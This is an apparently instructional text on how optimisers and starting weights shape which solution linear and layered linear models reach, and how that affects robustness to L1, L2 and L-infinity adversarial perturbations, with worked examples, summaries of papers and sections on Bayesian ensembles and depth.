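Plain gradient descent only adds combinations of the training inputs to the weights. Many other optimisers transform the gradient first, so their steps can leave the data subspace and put weight on a direction absent from the data, even when training starts at zero. How much this helps an attacker depends on how the optimiser measures step size and which norm limits the attack.

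### Steepest descent in a chosen norm

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length, with length measured in the L2 norm. Measuring it in another norm gives another optimiser. For any norm ‖·‖, steepest descent adds η times the vector v that minimises

∇L(w)·v + ½‖v‖².

The first term is the predicted change in the loss, and the second penalises long steps. The best v has norm ‖∇L‖\*, the dual norm of the gradient.

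Faghri and colleagues list the solution for three norms. With the L2 norm, v is the negative gradient, which gives gradient descent. With the L-infinity norm, every entry of v has the same size and the opposite sign to the matching gradient entry, which gives sign descent. With the L1 norm, v changes only the weight whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value, which gives coordinate descent. For example, if the gradient is (−2, −1), v is (2, 1) for gradient descent, (3, 3) for sign descent and (2, 0) for coordinate descent.

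### One training point, three solutions

Suppose the only training point is x = (2, 1) with target 1, the loss is the squared loss, and the weights start at zero. Until the model fits the point, the gradient is a negative multiple of (2, 1). Gradient descent therefore moves along (2, 1), sign descent along (1, 1), and coordinate descent along (1, 0). Each stops where 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. The last three columns give the distance from x to the decision boundary under each attack norm.

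| Method | Final weights | L-infinity attack | L2 attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.67 | **2.24** | 2.5 |
| Sign descent | (1/3, 1/3) | 1.5 | 2.12 | **3** |
| Coordinate descent | (0.5, 0) | **2** | 2 | 2 |

The direction (1, −2) is at right angles to the training point, so the training data has no component along it. Adding (1, −2) to an input does not change the gradient descent model's output, because 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0. The same addition changes the output by −1/3 after sign descent and by 0.5 after coordinate descent.

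Starting at zero gives the solution with the smallest L2 norm only if every step stays in the data subspace. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, also meets this condition.

### The max-margin theorem for any norm

For classification, Gunasekar and colleagues prove a general version of the max-margin result for gradient descent. On separable data with the exponential loss and small enough steps, steepest descent from any start drives the ratio

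minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ / ‖w‖

to its largest possible value γ, where ‖·‖ is the optimiser's own norm.

The proof rests on the fact that the dual norm of the gradient is always at least γL(w). With very small steps, each unit of distance that the weights travel therefore adds at least γ to −log L. Let m be the smallest product yᵢ w·xᵢ. The average loss over n examples is at least exp(−m)/n, so after the weights have travelled a distance P,

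m ≥ γP − log L(w₀) − log n, and ‖w‖ ≤ ‖w₀‖ + P.

As P grows, m/‖w‖ approaches γ, because the starting weights add only a fixed amount to each bound.

An attack's effect depends on the size of the weights, measured in the norm dual to the attack's, so the best optimiser against an attack is the one that uses that dual norm. Faghri and colleagues conclude that gradient descent converges to a classifier that is maximally robust to L2 attacks, sign descent to one maximally robust to L1 attacks, and coordinate descent to one maximally robust to L-infinity attacks. The bold entries in the table follow the same pattern.

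This guarantee applies in the limit of infinite training. In the running example, only the first weight has a nonzero gradient, so all three methods take identical steps. The first weight therefore outgrows the random weights on the dead inputs as slowly under coordinate descent as under gradient descent.

The squared loss has no equally general rule. With a single training point, each method fits the point exactly using the smallest weights in its own norm, but this can fail with two points. Gunasekar and colleagues ran steepest descent in the L4/3 norm, which lies between L1 and L2, on the points (1, 1, 1) with target 1 and (1, 2, 0) with target 10. The final weights depended on the step size, and even infinitely small steps did not lead to the minimum-norm solution.

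### What Adam does to dead and slanted directions

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m for the gradient and v for its square. As Ma and colleagues write it, each step changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant, typically 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If the averages contain only the current gradient and ε is negligible, every weight moves by η against the sign of its gradient, as in sign descent with steps of fixed size.

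For a dead input, the gradient is always zero, so Adam's moment estimates m and v stay at zero and the step is 0/ε = 0. Without weight decay, Adam therefore leaves the weight at its starting value, just as gradient descent does.

Fixed-size steps help the other weights outgrow the weight in an irrelevant direction. Under the logistic loss, sign descent with steps of 0.001 raises the first weight of the running example to 90 in about 90,000 steps, which brings the L-infinity distance to 0.9. With Adam, the first weight grows similarly fast until the gradient shrinks to about ε, when the weight is about 18 and the distance is about 0.65. After that, growth is logarithmic, as it is under gradient descent.

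Adam can move the weights along an absent direction if that direction combines several inputs. Suppose that each of the hundred dead inputs now equals 0.01 times the first input, so that every example is y × (1, 0.01, …, 0.01). The data still span only one dimension. Each weight's gradient is proportional to its input, but Adam divides by the gradient's typical size, which cancels the factor of 0.01. All 101 weights therefore grow equally from zero, and training under the squared loss ends with every weight at 0.5.

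The Adam model's L-infinity distance to the boundary is then 1/50.5, or about 0.02. Gradient descent from zero gives weights of 0.99 on the first input and 0.0099 on the others, with a distance of 0.5. The direction (1, −1, …, −1) is at right angles to every example, yet moving each input by just over 0.02 along it reverses the Adam model's prediction, while the gradient descent model's output stays the same.

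### Khoury's comparison of adaptive and standard methods

*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) analyses a larger problem of this kind, which Wilson and colleagues constructed in 2017. Adaptive methods, such as Adam, rescale each weight's step by its past gradients. In this problem, the first input equals the label, and the next two always equal 1. Each example also has five inputs of its own, which are zero in every other example. A positive example has a 1 in one of its own inputs, and a negative example has a 1 in all five. Most examples are positive.

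From a zero start under the squared loss, adaptive methods give the first three weights the same value τ. They give each private input used in training a weight of τ if its example is positive and −τ if it is negative. The model then outputs 4τ on positive training examples and −4τ on negative ones, so τ = ¼ fits every label. A new example's private inputs still have zero weight, so its output is τ(y + 2). This is positive for both labels, so the model classifies every new example as positive.

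The table gives the distance to the boundary for a new positive example after training on 60 positive and 40 negative examples.

| Method | L-infinity distance | L2 distance | New examples it classifies correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive methods | 0.011 | 0.18 | positive only |
| Gradient descent | 0.26 | 1.01 | all |
| Coordinate descent | 1 | 1 | all |

As the number of examples grows, both distances for the adaptive solution shrink towards zero, because each example adds private inputs with full-sized weights. Khoury proves that for gradient descent the L-infinity distance tends to ¼ and the L2 distance to 1. Gradient descent cannot reach the ideal weights (1, 0, 0, …) because they lie outside the data subspace. Coordinate descent with small steps reaches them because the first weight always has the largest gradient and is therefore the only one that changes.

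The adaptive solution does not withstand L-infinity attacks, although Khoury remarks that one might have expected it to because its weights have a small L-infinity norm. Because of the duality between optimiser and attack, a small L-infinity norm protects against L1 attacks instead. Under L1 attacks, the adaptive solution's training points are 4 from the boundary, compared with about 1 for gradient descent.

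Training on perturbed examples can make the final weights independent of the optimiser. For linear regression with L2 perturbations, Khoury proves that the loss has a single minimum for every perturbation size except possibly one, and that this minimum lies in the data subspace. At those sizes, any optimiser that minimises the loss ends at the same weights, whatever the starting point.

The neural network experiments give less clear results than the theory. Khoury scored each network by its average accuracy over a range of attack sizes. With ordinary training on MNIST, the adaptive method RMSprop did best against L-infinity attacks, scoring 0.33 to stochastic gradient descent's 0.22, while stochastic gradient descent did best against L2 attacks, 0.49 to 0.41. The pattern reversed on CIFAR-10, where gradient descent with momentum led narrowly against L-infinity attacks and the adaptive method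 AdaGrad against L2 attacks. When the networks trained on adversarial examples, non-adaptive methods had a small but more consistent advantage.

Ma and colleagues found a clearer difference across seven benchmark datasets. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and RMSprop had similar accuracy on ordinary inputs, but those trained with stochastic gradient descent were more robust to random noise and to L2 and L-infinity attacks.

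### Where Adam ends up on separable data

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove that Adam without the constant ε maximises minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ / ‖w‖∞ when it uses all the examples at every step. Sign descent has the same limit, so this version of Adam also favours robustness to L1 attacks. Zhang, Zou and Cao call the maximised quantity the L-infinity margin, after the norm of the weights, whereas *Flavors of Margin* (2024) names the same bias after L1. With suitably decreasing step sizes, the gap to the maximum shrinks roughly like t^(−1/3), much faster than the 1/log t of gradient descent.

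The theorem requires every weight to have a nonzero gradient at the start. Zhang and colleagues consider this a mild condition because it holds for inputs from a continuous distribution, but dead pixels violate it. With ε included, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent. In their experiments for *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) saw the weights first approach the sign descent limit, then drift towards the L2 limit. They consider this drift unrealistically late for typical values of ε.

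AdaGrad divides each step by the square root of the sum of past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that this sum stays bounded under the exponential loss, so early gradients never stop affecting the step sizes. The starting weights can therefore influence the final direction of the weights.

*Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that using one example per step can also change Adam's limit. Adam then averages the squares of the individual gradients instead of squaring their average. In one of the paper's datasets, all four entries of each example have the same absolute value, as in (2, 2, 2, −2). Adam's denominators are then nearly equal for all weights, so the rescaling has no effect and Adam converges to the L2 max-margin classifier. On random Gaussian data, it reached neither the L2 nor the sign descent limit. Signum, which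 is sign descent with momentum, approximately keeps its usual limit for any batch size if the momentum is close enough to 1.

Li, Tang and Zou (2026) extend the analysis to other norms in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*. For training without momentum, they can guarantee correct classification in the worst case only if each step uses all the data. Momentum brings small-batch training close to the maximum margin, and a correction that reduces gradient noise makes it converge to that margin exactly, though more slowly.

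### Muon and the spectral norm

Muon, a newer optimiser for large language models, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along different perpendicular directions. In its ideal form, Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Fan and colleagues prove that the corresponding method without momentum maximises the margin in that norm.

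For a linear classifier with one row of weights per class, each row of the gradient is a combination of training inputs. Muon changes only the gradient's nonzero singular values, which preserves this property. It therefore never changes the untrained component, so weights that start at zero stay at zero along any direction absent from the inputs, whether or not that direction lines up with a coordinate axis.

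The result differs if each input is a matrix and the model has one weight per entry. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, give an example much like the single-point one above. The input has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The L2 solution has diagonal weights of 0.4 and 0.2, while the spectral solution has 1/3 and 1/3 and so again puts weight on a direction absent from the input, (1, −2).

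The paper's main result is that practical Muon eventually loses the spectral bias. The standard version divides the gradient by its size plus a small constant, then applies five rounds of a polynomial formula to approximate the ideal step with less computation. Once the gradient is much smaller than that constant, the formula does little more than rescale it, and Muon behaves like gradient descent. Small enough steps then lead to the L2 max-margin classifier from any starting point. A version with a different polynomial recovers the spectral limit if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of training time.

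### When the optimiser does not match the attack

In classification, the optimiser's norm still matters when training on adversarial examples. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) studies steepest descent with very small steps on the worst-case exponential loss. If some linear model can classify every perturbed training point correctly, the weights converge in direction, from any start, to the classifier of smallest norm that does so. The optimiser determines which norm this is, so different optimisers can reach classifiers that are equally robust on the training points but differ on new ones.

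Their error bounds show when this matters for L-infinity attacks. If k of the d true weights are nonzero and of ordinary size, the attack adds a term proportional to √(kd) to the bound for L2 solutions, but only to k for L1 solutions. With k = 4 and d = 512, these factors are about 45 and 4. But if the true weights are dense and the inputs are mostly zeros, the bound is lower for L2 solutions, even under an L-infinity attack.

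In simulations with 512 inputs and dense weights and data, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well after ordinary training. After adversarial training on few examples, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. The difference disappears as the training perturbations approach the largest size that any linear model can withstand, because all the max-margin solutions then coincide.

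The linear theory does not reliably predict which optimiser will work better for a neural network. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell 2s from 7s in MNIST under L-infinity attacks of size 0.2. Sign descent was 4.11 percentage points more accurate than gradient descent on attacked test images, although both reached 100% on attacked training images. With convolutional networks, gradient descent did better.

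## Is zero the best place to start?

For a single linear model, starting at zero works better on average than starting at random. Zero is the best starting value for a weight when nothing suggests whether the weight should be positive or negative. Weights learned on a related task can work better or worse than zero. Random starts are useful for measuring uncertainty, because models trained from several of them make different predictions on inputs that the data do not cover.

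### The error that training leaves behind

Zero is a safe start because the loss of a single-layer linear model is convex, so it has no poor local minimum where gradient descent could get stuck. With small enough steps, training from zero reaches the same loss as training from anywhere else. (In a layered linear model, by contrast, the gradient is zero when every layer's weights are zero, so training never begins.)

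Suppose that some true weight vector w\* produces the labels without noise, so y = Xw\*. Let P = I − X⁺X be the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector outside the data subspace. By the limit formula for the squared loss, gradient descent ends at w∞ = X⁺Xw\* + Pw₀, and therefore

w\* − w∞ = P(w\* − w₀).

After training, only the initial error outside the data subspace remains, so the squared error of the final weights is ‖P(w\* − w₀)‖². Label noise adds a term that is the same for every starting point.

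Now let the starting weights be random and independent of w\*, each with mean zero and variance s². Expanding the square gives

‖P(w\* − w₀)‖² = ‖Pw\*‖² − 2(Pw\*)·(Pw₀) + ‖Pw₀‖².

The middle term averages zero, because the start has no tendency to point towards or away from w\*. The last term averages s² for each of the d − r untrained directions. The average squared error is therefore

‖Pw\*‖² + s²(d − r),

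and a start at zero leaves only the first term. In the running example, the true weights on the hundred dead inputs are zero and s² is 0.01, so the random start adds 100 × 0.01 = 1.

A random start can still happen to give a lower error than starting at zero. In the earlier case of 150 examples and 300 inputs, with true weights of variance 1, starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 do better than zero in about 27% of draws, though they rarely reduce the error by more than 3%. With a standard deviation of 1, they almost never do better.

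The same expansion shows that if the plausible values of w\* average to some vector m, then m is the best starting point. Zero is equally good only if m has no component outside the data subspace.

### Starting variance, accuracy and stopping time

Liao and Couillet (2018), in *The Dynamics of Learning*, study how the starting weights affect classification accuracy. Their data come from two Gaussian classes centred at μ and −μ, with variance 1 in each of p coordinates. They train a linear model on n examples labelled +1 or −1, using gradient flow on the squared loss. Each starting weight has variance σ²/p, so the squared length of the starting weight vector is about σ².

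When n and p are large, the error rate is Q(E/√V), where Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z. E is the average output for the positive class, and V is the squared length of the weights, which equals the variance of the output within a class. The starting variance appears only in V, so a random start makes the outputs noisier without moving the class averages apart.

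With c = p/n weights per example, the largest possible value of E/√V is

‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + c),

and a model can attain it only if σ² = 0. For ‖μ‖ = 2 and two examples per weight, this gives an error rate of 3.0%, compared with 2.3% for a classifier that knows μ.

The starting point also affects when to stop training. From zero, the first small step points along the average of yᵢxᵢ, which estimates the direction between the class centres. According to the formulas for E and V, this direction already attains the maximum, and further training only fits noise. A random start needs more time because training must first shrink the starting weights. Liao and Couillet's plots for c = ½ show that a smaller starting variance raises the best accuracy and shortens the time needed to reach it.

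In this example, training to the end raises the error rate to 9.1% wherever the weights start, because there are enough examples to erase the starting weights. When there are more weights than examples, the general formula for V keeps a term σ²(1 − 1/c) however long training lasts. The paper's simpler formula for the end of training omits this term. With ‖μ‖ = 2 and two weights per example, the final error rate is 12.4% when the weights start at zero, 14.1% when σ² = 0.1 and 23.3% when σ² = 1.

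The predicted learning curves closely matched training on MNIST 1s and 7s, with 784 examples of 784 pixels each. But Liao and Couillet added noise to the images and rescaled each class to fit the model's assumptions. They also tested only σ² = 0.1, so the experiment supports the formulas more than it supports the comparison between starts.

They recommend a starting variance very close to zero but not exactly zero, so that a network's hidden units can become different from one another. Their own model has no hidden units, so starting it at exactly zero has no disadvantage.

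### What a start at zero assumes

Starting at zero amounts to assuming that directions absent from the training data have no effect on the label. This assumption is right for dead pixels, but it can fail when the model is used in new conditions.

Suppose a courier firm trains a model to predict delivery times in minutes from distance in kilometres and rainfall in millimetres per hour. It trains the model in a new city during the dry season, when rainfall is always zero. The true weights in that city are 5 for distance and 2.5 for rainfall. Starting from zero weights, training gives 5 for distance and 0 for rainfall, so the model predicts 10 minutes for a 2-kilometre trip in 4 millimetres per hour of rain, when the true time is 20 minutes.

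If the firm already has a model from another city, with weights (4, 3), it can start from those. Training corrects the first weight to 5 and leaves the second at 3. The prediction is now 22 minutes, which is much closer.

But suppose the new city has covered cycle paths, so that rain has no effect and the true weights are (5, 0). Starting from zero then gives the correct prediction of 10 minutes, while starting from the old weights still gives 22. More dry-season data would not reveal the mistake. With one untrained direction, the old weight is a better start than zero exactly when it lies between zero and twice the true weight.

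An attacker can also exploit a harmful inherited weight. Every model that starts from the same published weights inherits the same untrained component, so a perturbation that uses this component to shift one model's output shifts the output of all the others by the same amount.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning in linear regression

Practitioners call the first round of training pretraining and the second fine-tuning. If both tasks have the same true weights and no label noise, the error formula applies twice. Pretraining from zero leaves the error P_S w\*, where P_S removes the component in the subspace of the source data. Fine-tuning then leaves P_T P_S w\*, where P_T does the same for the target data.

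If each subspace consists of whole input coordinates, only the weights on coordinates missing from both datasets keep their errors. Otherwise, pretraining can make the final weights less accurate even when its labels are correct. For example, suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and the only target example is x = (1, 1) with y = 2. Training from zero finds the true weights. Pretraining on the source input (1, 0), whose correct label is 1, gives weights of (1, 0), and fine-tuning then moves them to (1.5, 0.5). If the source data also included the input (0, 1) with its correct label, pretraining alone would find the true weights.

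*The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2022) treats the general case, in which the source and target inputs have different covariances. Stochastic gradient descent runs on the source examples and then on the target examples, with shrinking steps. The paper's bound on the target error can be small if target data are plentiful and fine-tuning uses large steps, which works much like ordinary training. It can also be small when target data are scarce, if source data are abundant and the two covariances are well aligned.

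The true weights can also differ between tasks, as in the delivery example. If pretraining finds the source weights w_S exactly, the final squared error is ‖P_T(w\* − w_S)‖², so it depends only on how the tasks differ in directions that the target data lack. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) extends the idea to very wide two-layer networks whose weights stay near their starting values. Its error bound also falls as the two tasks become more alike.

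The limit on the step size depends on the inputs, so starting from pretrained weights does not raise it. In the simulations for *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025), a step size of 0.1 taken from earlier work made training diverge in every set-up. In one set-up, a step size of 0.001 worked.

### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

Suppose we train several models on the same data from different random starts. By the limit formula, the output of each on a new input x is

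(X⁺y)·x + w₀·(Px).

The first term is the same for all the models. The second varies between them with a standard deviation of s‖Px‖, where ‖Px‖ is the distance from x to the data subspace. So for any input inside the subspace, all the models make the same prediction, and the typical difference between their predictions grows in proportion to the input's distance from the subspace.

In the running example, all the models give the same output on ordinary inputs. But an attack designed for one model's untrained weights has much less effect on the others, so a gap between that model's output and the rest clearly signals a problem. If every model starts at zero, they all end with identical weights, so their outputs never differ and comparing them can't reveal an attack.

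### When trained models are exact Bayesian samples

The essay *how to think about overparameterized models* describes training as random sampling from the weights that fit the data perfectly. The key problem, according to the essay, is how the distribution of starting weights relates to the distribution of trained weights. For linear regression, Bayesian statistics gives an exact answer.

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what we believe about the weights before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. Suppose the weights are independent Gaussians under the prior, each with mean zero and variance s², and the labels contain no noise. Then the part of the weights inside the data subspace must equal X⁺y. The part outside is independent of it, so it keeps its prior distribution. The posterior is therefore Gaussian, with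 mean X⁺y and covariance s²P.

Gradient descent produces the same distribution if w₀ is a random draw from the prior. Training then ends at X⁺y + Pw₀, which has mean X⁺y and covariance s²P, so each run yields one exact sample from the posterior. Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani presented this method as "sample-then-optimize" at the 2017 NIPS workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*.

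The result holds only if the model is linear in the weights it trains and training reaches an exact fit under the squared loss. The starting weights must also be Gaussian. Setting each weight to +0.1 or −0.1 at random gives the correct mean and covariance but the wrong distribution. Plain gradient descent also requires the same prior variance for every weight. For example, if the prior variances are 1 and 4 and the training example is x = (1, 1) with y = 2, the posterior mean is (0.4, 1.6), but the trained models average (1, 1).

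Noisy labels require two changes, which *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) derives. Each model gets its own copy of the labels with fresh random noise εᵢ added, and a penalty pulls its weights towards its own start. If the label noise has variance τ², the model minimises

(1/τ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ + εᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + (1/s²)‖w − w₀‖².

An ordinary ridge penalty would pull the untrained component towards zero instead, and so remove the disagreement between models.

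Such samples can be used for Thompson sampling, a method for choosing experiments. It draws a random model from the posterior and tries whatever that model predicts to be best. Untrained weights are useful because they lead to experiments in unexplored directions. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) describes how to get the samples by training only a neural network's last layer, which is a linear model of the features from the earlier layers.

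He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain that when all the layers are trained, an ordinary group of networks no longer has an exact Bayesian interpretation under the squared loss, even if the networks are infinitely wide. The networks' initial outputs vary too little, because their randomness matches only the last layer's contribution to what training can change. They restore this interpretation for infinitely wide networks by adding a fixed random function to each network's output.

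Another approach is to replace the trained network with a linear approximation around its final weights. In *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) build a group of these linear models, training each one from the final weights plus new Gaussian noise. For the squared loss, they prove that this gives samples from a Bayesian posterior if the gradients of the network's outputs on the training examples are linearly independent. The theorem doesn't cover the usual classification loss, but the method still worked well in practice. On MNIST, it was about as good at telling digits from unfamiliar images as an ordinary group of separately trained networks. Its detection score was 0.930, against 0.932 for the ordinary group and 0.888 for a single network. It took 106 seconds, compared with 2,845 for the ordinary group.

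Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, train a Gaussian distribution over the weights instead of separate models. For linear regression with more weights than examples, they prove that gradient descent started at the prior finds the distribution closest to the prior among those that fit the data. Their result for separable classification is similar, but the average weights grow logarithmically with training time, while the spread outside the data subspace keeps its starting size. Long training therefore makes the disagreement between models drawn from the distribution small relative to their outputs.

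### Averaging reduces fragility slowly

Each model trained from a random start is as fragile as before, but the average of many such models is less fragile. Averaging the outputs of linear models is equivalent to averaging their weights. This leaves the shared part of the weights unchanged, while the untrained components partly cancel, so their typical size falls by a factor of √K for K models. The table shows the effect in the running example.

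| Models averaged | L1 norm of the weights on dead inputs | L-infinity distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One model started at zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ten models are enough to remove most of the damage under L2 attacks. Under L-infinity attacks, it takes about 5,200 models to reach 90% of the full distance, while a single model started at zero reaches all of it.

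A small group of models still makes attacks harder to hide. An attacker who knows all ten models could look for a perturbation that changes every prediction, so that the attack can't be detected from disagreement between the models. Such a perturbation must also change the average prediction, so its size must be at least 0.29, compared with 0.09 for a single model.

A plain linear model can provide both benefits with less computation and no random start. Training from zero gives X⁺y, which is the posterior mean, and the standard deviation s‖Px‖ can be calculated directly from the training inputs. This calculation becomes slow for large datasets, since the usual methods take time proportional to the cube of the number of examples. Training a group of models from random starts then estimates the same uncertainty with less computation.

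## What changes when a linear model has several layers?

A linear model with several layers computes the same kind of function as one with a single layer, but gradient descent can reach a different solution. If every weight starts at zero, the weights never change, and if they all start very small, they change slowly at first. First-layer weights along directions absent from the training data still never change, but the later layers multiply them, so their effect on the output can grow or shrink. In some layered models, gradient descent also tends to reach solutions that use only a few inputs.

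### All-zero weights never train

A two-layer linear model computes several weighted sums of the inputs, called hidden units, and then a weighted sum of the hidden units. If the matrix W holds the first-layer weights and the vector a holds the second-layer weights, the output is

f(x) = a·(Wx) = (Wᵀa)·x.

The model is therefore still linear in x, with effective weights w = Wᵀa. The distance from an input to the decision boundary depends only on w, but training adjusts W and a separately. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to w, which is a combination of training inputs, as before. By the chain rule,

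∇_a L = Wg and ∇_W L = agᵀ.

If W and a are both zero, both gradients are zero and gradient descent doesn't move. In deeper models, the gradient for each layer contains the product of all the other layers, so training can't start if any two layers are zero. If only one layer is zero, that layer usually has a nonzero gradient, and training can begin.

The all-zero point is a saddle point, not a minimum. With two layers of one weight each, a and b, and a target of 1, the loss is ½(1 − ab)². Moving a and b slightly away from zero in the same direction lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions raises it.

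Training that starts near the saddle point is slow, especially in deep models. Suppose w is the product of L equal weights, the target is 1 and w starts at one millionth. Gradient flow then gives

dw/dt = L w^(2−2/L) (1 − w).

| Layers | Time for w to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 99 |
| 10 | 7,900 |

He and colleagues prove a general bound in their Theorem 2.3. It assumes a balanced start, in which neighbouring layers satisfy W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_l W_lᵀ. With one weight per layer, all the weights then have the same absolute value. If the effective weights start with a small length ε, the time they take to move a distance of ε/2 is at least a constant times ε^(2/L−1), where L is the number of layers. For ten layers the exponent is −0.8, so a start ten times smaller makes the bound about six times longer.

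### The first layer stays fixed, but its effect changes

In the running example, take a two-layer model with one hidden unit:

f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀₁x₁₀₁).

The weights b₂ to b₁₀₁ act on the dead inputs, so their gradients are always zero. Suppose they start at ±0.1 while a and b₁ start at 0.5. Under the squared loss, a and b₁ grow together until both equal 1. The effective weights on the dead inputs are a times ±0.1, so they double from ±0.05 to ±0.1 even though b₂ to b₁₀₁ never change. If a and b₁ start at 2 instead, the effective weights on the dead inputs fall from ±0.2 to ±0.1.

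Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, derive the general formula for two layers. In the notation used earlier, with P = I − X⁺X, an exact fit ends at

w∞ = X⁺y + P W₀ᵀ a∞.

The single-layer formula is the same, but with w₀ in place of W₀ᵀa∞. In the two-layer model, the leftover term combines the first layer's starting values with the second layer's final values.

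### When depth shrinks the leftover weights

In a balanced model with L layers, all the layers have the same size s, and the effective weight vector has length s^L. The part of the first layer that acts on absent directions is fixed, and the other L − 1 layers multiply it by s^(L−1). The effective weights on absent directions therefore change in proportion to

‖w‖^(1−1/L).

They grow if training makes the whole effective weight vector longer, and shrink if it makes the vector shorter.

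Theorem 2.4 of He and colleagues puts bounds on this change. Let r be the length of the effective weights on the relevant directions and p the length of those on the absent directions, with r₀ and p₀ their starting values. If the relevant weights start too large, in a sense the theorem makes precise, then

p² ≤ p₀² − (L − 1) p₀² (r₀² − r²) / (L r₀² + p₀²).

A matching bound shows that p grows when the relevant weights start inside an ellipsoid whose boundary passes through zero and the best-fitting weights. Both results assume that the relevant weights do not cross this boundary during training. For example, if there is one relevant input and its best weight is 1, the leftover weights grow while that input's weight is between 0 and 1 and shrink while it is above 1.

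The next table applies the exact rule to the running example. The effective weights on the hundred dead inputs always start at ±0.1, and the first weight starts at either 0.1 or 2.

| Layers | Final dead weights, start at 0.1 | L-infinity distance | Final dead weights, start at 2 | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.100 | 0.091 | ±0.100 | 0.091 |
| 2 | ±0.127 | 0.073 | ±0.075 | 0.118 |
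| 5 | ±0.174 | 0.054 | ±0.059 | 0.144 |
| 100 | ±0.484 | 0.020 | ±0.050 | 0.165 |

He and colleagues plot the paths for 5 and 100 layers and find the same pattern. Depth helps only when training has to shrink the weights, and small starting weights usually have to grow.

Smaller starting weights still leave smaller weights on the dead inputs, but depth weakens the benefit. When the effective weights already start small, dividing all their starting values by 100 divides the final weights on the dead inputs by about 10 in a two-layer model, but only by about 1.6 in a ten-layer one.

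The same rule explains how training can get stuck near zero after starting far from it. He and colleagues simulated a ten-layer model that started with effective weights of (−2, 1). The first weight had to become positive, and the second input was weak noise. As the first weight approaches zero, the weight vector gets shorter and the second weight shrinks with it. If the second input were exactly zero, the vector's length would fall to about 0.0007 before the first weight changed sign. In the simulation, the weights stayed near zero for about 60,000 iterations. He and colleagues add that this is generally hard to notice with stochastic gradient descent and the usual random starts.

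### Which starts lead to the minimum-norm solution

In a single-layer model, gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution if the starting weights lie in the data subspace. Min and colleagues show that the same condition on the effective weights is not enough for two layers. In the model with one hidden unit, suppose a starts at 0, b₁ at 1 and the other first-layer weights at ±0.1. All the effective weights then start at zero, but training raises a to 0.79, and the effective weights on the dead inputs end at ±0.079.

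Each column of W holds the weights from one input to all the hidden units. In the running example, the effective weights on the dead inputs stay at zero if those inputs' columns start perpendicular both to a and to the first input's column. Training moves a only within the space spanned by the starting values of a and the first input's column, so a stays perpendicular to the dead inputs' columns. For example, with two hidden units, the first input's column could start at (1, 0), the dead inputs' columns at (0, ±0.1) and a at (0, 0). Training then changes only the weights of the first hidden unit.

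Meeting these conditions exactly requires knowing the data subspace in advance. A wide model with random weights nearly meets them, because independent random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular. Min and colleagues prove that if each starting weight has variance 1/h, where h is the number of hidden units, the distance from the minimum-norm solution shrinks like 1/√h. In the running example, the effective weights on the dead inputs typically end up about 1.2/√h in size. The L-infinity distance is then about 0.10 with 100 hidden units, 0.51 with 10,000 and 0.91 with a million.

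The start also determines the speed of training. With one weight in each layer and a target of y, gradient flow never changes the imbalance d = a² − b². The loss falls at a relative rate of

2√(d² + 4(ab)²).

If a and b both start at 0.001, the initial rate is only 0.000004. If they start at 1 and 0, the effective weight is also near zero, but the rate never falls below 2. Min and colleagues extend this to matrices and prove exponential convergence if the layers are sufficiently unbalanced or the starting output is close enough to the target.

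*On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) also proves a condition for gradient descent to reach the minimum-norm solution in a linear model with one hidden layer, and studies deeper linear models. It suggests choosing the starting weights to suit the data.

### The diagonal model: from minimum L2 to minimum L1

The layered models above connect every input to every hidden unit. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study a simpler model in which each input has its own pair of weights:

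wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

All the uᵢ and vᵢ start at the same value α, so the effective weights start at zero, but the model does not start at the saddle point. For a dead input, uᵢ and vᵢ never change, so its effective weight stays exactly zero. If they had started at different random values, the difference of their squares would remain after training.

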